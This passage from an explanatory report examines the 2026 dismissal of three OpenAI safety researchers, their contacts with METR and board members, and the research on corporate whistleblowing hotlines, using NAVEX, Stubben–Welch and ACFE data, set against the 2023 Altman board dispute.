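The researchers' own statements confirm that OpenAI had something to investigate. Wang opened an executive's sensitive email, and Balesni shared company material with outsiders after editing it. If Balesni misjudged what was sensitive, or if there were other incidents none of the three has mentioned, OpenAI could have had a proper reason to act. Employers often keep quiet about dismissals to protect the people involved.

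On the other hand, OpenAI has asked the public to accept a serious charge without giving details. Korbak says the company privately gave METR as the reason, but OpenAI didn't mention METR when it explained itself to Forlini. Both accounts may describe the same offence, since OpenAI could object to what he sent METR without objecting to his talking to it. If so, the company could have said that without revealing anything confidential.

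NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the researchers' allegation that the stated reasons for their firing were pretexts. The public evidence is too thin to confirm or rule this out. It better supports their complaint that the rules were unclear. All three had years of experience in AI safety and say they thought they were following the rules.

In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. In that case too, it was unclear at first what information they were accused of leaking.

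The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. The company replied that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside safety assessors and would announce details in the following weeks, BNN Bloomberg reported.

#### The board's part

Balesni's conversations with board members suggest that directors were in touch with researchers below the top rank in 2026, which couldn't be said of most staff in 2023. But he was discussing a project he thought the leadership supported, not complaining about an executive. The letter doesn't name the directors or describe what they knew about the material he shared. The directors could clear up part of the dispute by saying what they had approved.

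The letter also mentions rumours inside OpenAI, including "allegations about a shared board-level memo". The researchers wrote that the company had never raised this with them and that they believed it rested on a mistaken assumption. They didn't explain who wrote the memo, what it was about or who had supposedly shared it with whom. OpenAI doesn't mention a memo in the statements that reporters quoted. The rumour is not evidence that any of the three sent the board a complaint, or that OpenAI fired them for doing so.

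SB 53 might protect some of what they did. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. A director could arguably qualify, so if Balesni had warned board members of a catastrophic danger, the law might have protected that warning. The law doesn't cover reports to private nonprofits such as METR, so Korbak would have to rely on his argument that OpenAI had assigned him to talk to METR.

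None of the three has said that they used the Integrity Line before OpenAI dismissed them, so the case doesn't show how well the hotline works. It is better evidence of how the Safety and Security Committee handles staff concerns, because the researchers wrote to it directly, without going through Compliance. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. No public reply from the committee has surfaced. OpenAI responded as a company and defended its management's decision.

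The committee may have replied privately or looked into the dismissals without announcing it, and directors have good reasons not to discuss personnel cases in public. It could still have told OpenAI's staff that it had read the letter and whether it was reviewing what happened. An employee considering writing to the committee in October 2026 had no public sign that anyone there would answer.

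## Studies of reporting hotlines at other companies

The OpenAI firing is a single case, so it can't show how often staff complaints reach the right people or turn out to be true. Researchers have much more data on hotlines, which are the phone lines, web forms and email addresses that companies give employees for reporting misconduct. Most hotline reports go to managers, so the studies are a less reliable guide to complaints that go to directors.

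### The rule for listed companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. According to Mondaq's *SEC Issues Final Rules on Audit Committee Standards*, section 301 of the act requires a listed company's audit committee (the directors who oversee its accounts) to set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting and auditing. Employees must be able to submit these complaints confidentially and anonymously. The committee can also hire its own lawyers, and the company must fund the committee.

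The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) put section 301 into effect with a rule in April 2003. The rule covers companies with securities listed on an American exchange. OpenAI had no listed securities in 2023, so the rule did not apply to it.

If OpenAI had been a publicly listed company, its staff would have had a confidential route for accounting complaints, but few of the complaints about Altman concerned accounting. The closest was about his ownership of the Startup Fund, because D'Angelo had asked whether the fund was fair to OpenAI's investors. The route would not have covered Murati's complaint that Altman undermined her or Toner's complaint about the GPT-4 approvals.

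Even accounting complaints may not go to a director first. The audit committee has to set up the procedures, but companies usually hire an outside firm to run the hotline. Reports then go to whichever department seems best able to handle them, such as human resources or the general counsel's office.

### Testing the hotlines

In *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), Soltes, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies by making four inquiries to each, about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. Each inquiry described a concern and asked the company what to do about it. Soltes could see whether anyone answered, although outsiders usually can't see how a company deals with an accusation. He published a later version of the study in 2020 as *Paper Versus Practice*.

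At a fifth of the companies, he met at least one obstacle to reporting by phone, web or email. He counted twelve kinds, including disconnected phone lines, emails that bounced and links to the wrong website. Many would have stopped a report altogether. Auditors and regulators usually had not checked whether hotlines worked, so a company could have a broken one for years without finding out.

Once Soltes got through, more than 90 percent of companies replied in good time. This is good evidence that companies don't set up hotlines only to protect themselves in court. But when he asked about bribery, companies he expected to have weak financial controls tended to say it was fine to go ahead, without first asking for more information. He also found that 13 percent of companies discouraged anonymous reports, for example by urging callers to identify themselves. This was more common at companies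 regulators had recently penalised.

A prompt reply doesn't mean anyone will investigate. Soltes quotes a manager at ADT, a home security company, who wrote that its hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year and that nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. The manager found more than seven calls over two years about one scheme, which cost ADT over $100,000. The loss might have been $7,000 if someone had investigated the first call. OpenAI's hotline might well pass Soltes's test, but he did not test what happens to an accusation against the chief executive.

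### Hotline use and lawsuits

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, two accounting professors, studied whether companies with busier hotlines get into less legal trouble. Many executives would expect them to get into more. In a 2018 article for NAVEX Global, a company that runs hotlines, they wrote that many leadership teams aimed to receive no reports. A company can easily achieve this by not telling its staff that the hotline exists.

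In a 2018 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch summarised an early version of their study, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*. Their data covered more than 900 public companies but did not include the text of the reports or the names in them. They measured hotline use in three ways, including the number of reports from employees, and compared companies by standard deviation, a common measure of how much a group varies.

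| Change linked to hotline use one standard deviation higher | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlement costs | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

According to U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*, a study published by Stubben and Welch in 2020 linked more internal reports to fewer, smaller government fines and lawsuits.

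The link with lawsuits is modest and may not be causal. A company that would otherwise face 100 lawsuits would face about 96 the next year. Stubben and Welch answer one objection well, that serious wrongdoing might produce both reports and lawsuits. If that were the main explanation, companies with more reports would have more lawsuits, but they had fewer.

But good management could produce the same pattern. The busier hotlines tended to belong to older, more profitable companies, and companies with weaker corporate governance used theirs less. Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing can signal that your firm is doing something right* includes a quote that profitable firms "have more resources to throw at better governance", including hotlines. A well-run company that encourages staff to speak up probably also breaks fewer laws, and it might face just as few lawsuits without a hotline. Stubben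 and Welch used observational data, so they couldn't fully separate the two explanations.

These studies suggest that hotlines help because managers learn about problems early enough to fix them. That explanation is plausible for theft from a warehouse or harassment in a branch office. It fits OpenAI less well, because Altman had Murati's written complaints for more than a year before the firing and, by her account, the problems continued.

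### Anonymous, named and in-person reports

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* is the largest recent collection of figures, covering 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells hotline services and draws the data from its clients. Most of the reports come from North America. NAVEX counts a report as substantiated if the organisation closed it as wholly or partly correct, and leaves out reports with too little information to judge. The table gives the median organisation's substantiation rate.

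| Kind of report | Share substantiated in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Named | 50% |
| Anonymous | 34% |
| Made by telephone hotline | 33% |
| Made by web form | 39% |
| Made by other means, generally in person | 60% |

Investigators can go back to a named employee with questions, which probably explains much of the gap between named and anonymous reports. At the median organisation, only 31 percent of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up. An investigator who can't ask for a date or a document may have to close a true complaint as unproven. Still, organisations substantiated about a third of the anonymous reports they could judge, so a board that ignored all of them would miss a lot of real misconduct.

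Anonymity can't be the whole explanation, because people who use web forms are more likely to withhold their names than people who phone, yet organisations substantiate web reports more often.

The figure for reports made by other means is the most relevant to OpenAI, where the independent directors heard nearly everything through conversations and emails. It seems to favour informal contact over hotlines, but two habits could raise it even if talking in person did not make complaints more accurate. Employees may raise a matter in person only when they have good evidence or trust the listener, and managers may not record trivial complaints they hear in passing.

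Informal contact seems to bring in many complaints that hotlines miss. Organisations that logged reports from every source recorded a median of 2.36 per 100 employees, compared with 1.06 at those that counted only hotline calls and web forms. An organisation that looks only at its hotline figures could therefore overlook more than half of what its staff report.

### Secondhand reports

Most people would trust a witness over someone repeating what a witness said. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019), Stubben and Welch reported a surprising result from more than 2 million reports made to over 1,000 listed American companies between 2004 and 2017. Management was 47.7 percent more likely to substantiate a secondhand report than a firsthand one. If companies substantiated 30 of every 100 firsthand reports, for example, they would substantiate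 about 44 of every 100 secondhand ones. (Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) has "nearly twice as likely" in its abstract, which is well above the figure Stubben and Welch gave.)

Stubben and Welch offer two explanations. Employees often file petty complaints about how someone has treated them, but rarely file them on a colleague's behalf. People who saw serious wrongdoing may also keep quiet because they took part in it, so the company gets only a secondhand report.

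A third explanation is that managers decide which reports count as substantiated, and some of the difference may come from what they believe about the reporter. *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on why managers favoured secondhand reports. Managers suspected that people reporting their own experiences were acting out of self-interest, and assumed that people pass on others' concerns only when those concerns are legitimate. However, Stubben and Welch found that companies with more secondhand reports had fewer lawsuits and government fines, which suggests that the reports contained useful information.

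These studies offer only limited support for the Altman memo, in which Sutskever took several claims from Murati. The managers in the experiments trusted secondhand reporters because the reporters seemed to have nothing to gain, but Sutskever wanted Altman dismissed and had a vote on it. The studies also don't distinguish stories passed through one person from those passed through two, like the memo's claim about Y Combinator. And companies normally investigate a report before calling it substantiated, a step the directors largely skipped. The research supports investigating secondhand claims, as Sutskever himself later recommended, but not acting on them unchecked.

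### Claims of retaliation

In 2025, organisations substantiated 16 percent of claims that they had retaliated against someone for speaking up, down from 18 percent a year earlier, according to NAVEX. Retaliation claims made up 1.2 percent of all reports.

Some of the rejected claims were surely wrong, because an employee who has complained can also be bad at the job. But retaliation is unusually hard to prove, because the employer nearly always has another reason for the dismissal or warning, and the investigator has to decide which reason was the real one. Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI over his dismissal raises this problem. The organisations in these figures are also judging their own conduct, or paying someone else to judge it. The low rate therefore shouldn't reassure a board that retaliation is rare, and employees who have been punished may not want to risk a second complaint.

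### Complaints about the chief executive

Few of the reports in these studies resemble what Sutskever and Murati told the directors. Nearly half of NAVEX's 2025 reports concerned workplace conduct, such as discrimination, harassment and incivility, and only about 2 percent concerned accounting. None of NAVEX's 24 categories covers a chief executive who misleads the board.

Such complaints would be rare at any one company. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025. At that rate, a company of 770 employees, OpenAI's size in November 2023, would get about 13 reports a year, and perhaps one about accounting every three years. A complaint about the chief executive might come once a decade, so a hotline's record with ordinary reports would be little help in predicting how the company would handle one.

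Research on fraud includes more cases involving senior people. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from an association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated. Tips uncovered 43 percent of them, far more than any other method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Among whistleblowers who went to a person instead of a formal reporting channel, 32 percent went first to their direct supervisor. No other recipient, including boards and audit committees, accounted for more than 15 percent.

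Murati did what these whistleblowers most often do, but her supervisor was Altman, which left her nobody else to go to inside management.

Owners and executives committed 16 percent of the frauds. Theirs typically went undetected for 23 months, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees, and the median loss was more than nine times as large. Executives can override the checks that catch other people, and staff may be more afraid to report them. However, ACFE counts only cases in which someone used their position to enrich themselves at the organisation's expense, and nobody has shown that Altman did this.

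Hotlines may do little for executives who want to report their boss. In *Improving the Flow of Information to the Audit Committee*, Lipman argues that the hotlines companies set up under Sarbanes-Oxley have mostly failed to get managers to bypass the chief executive and report to the audit committee. This is an opinion, not a measurement, but it fits what happened at OpenAI, where Sutskever and Murati could both reach a director by phone and had little need for anonymity.

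The stakes were also higher than in most hotline reports. In NAVEX's data, about a fifth of substantiated complaints about workplace conduct ended with someone leaving the company, and about two-fifths ended in lesser discipline. A company can usually dismiss an engineer or a branch manager and keep operating normally. OpenAI's directors had to judge both whether the evidence against Altman was true and whether the company could survive his removal. The hotline studies don't measure how well boards make the second judgment.
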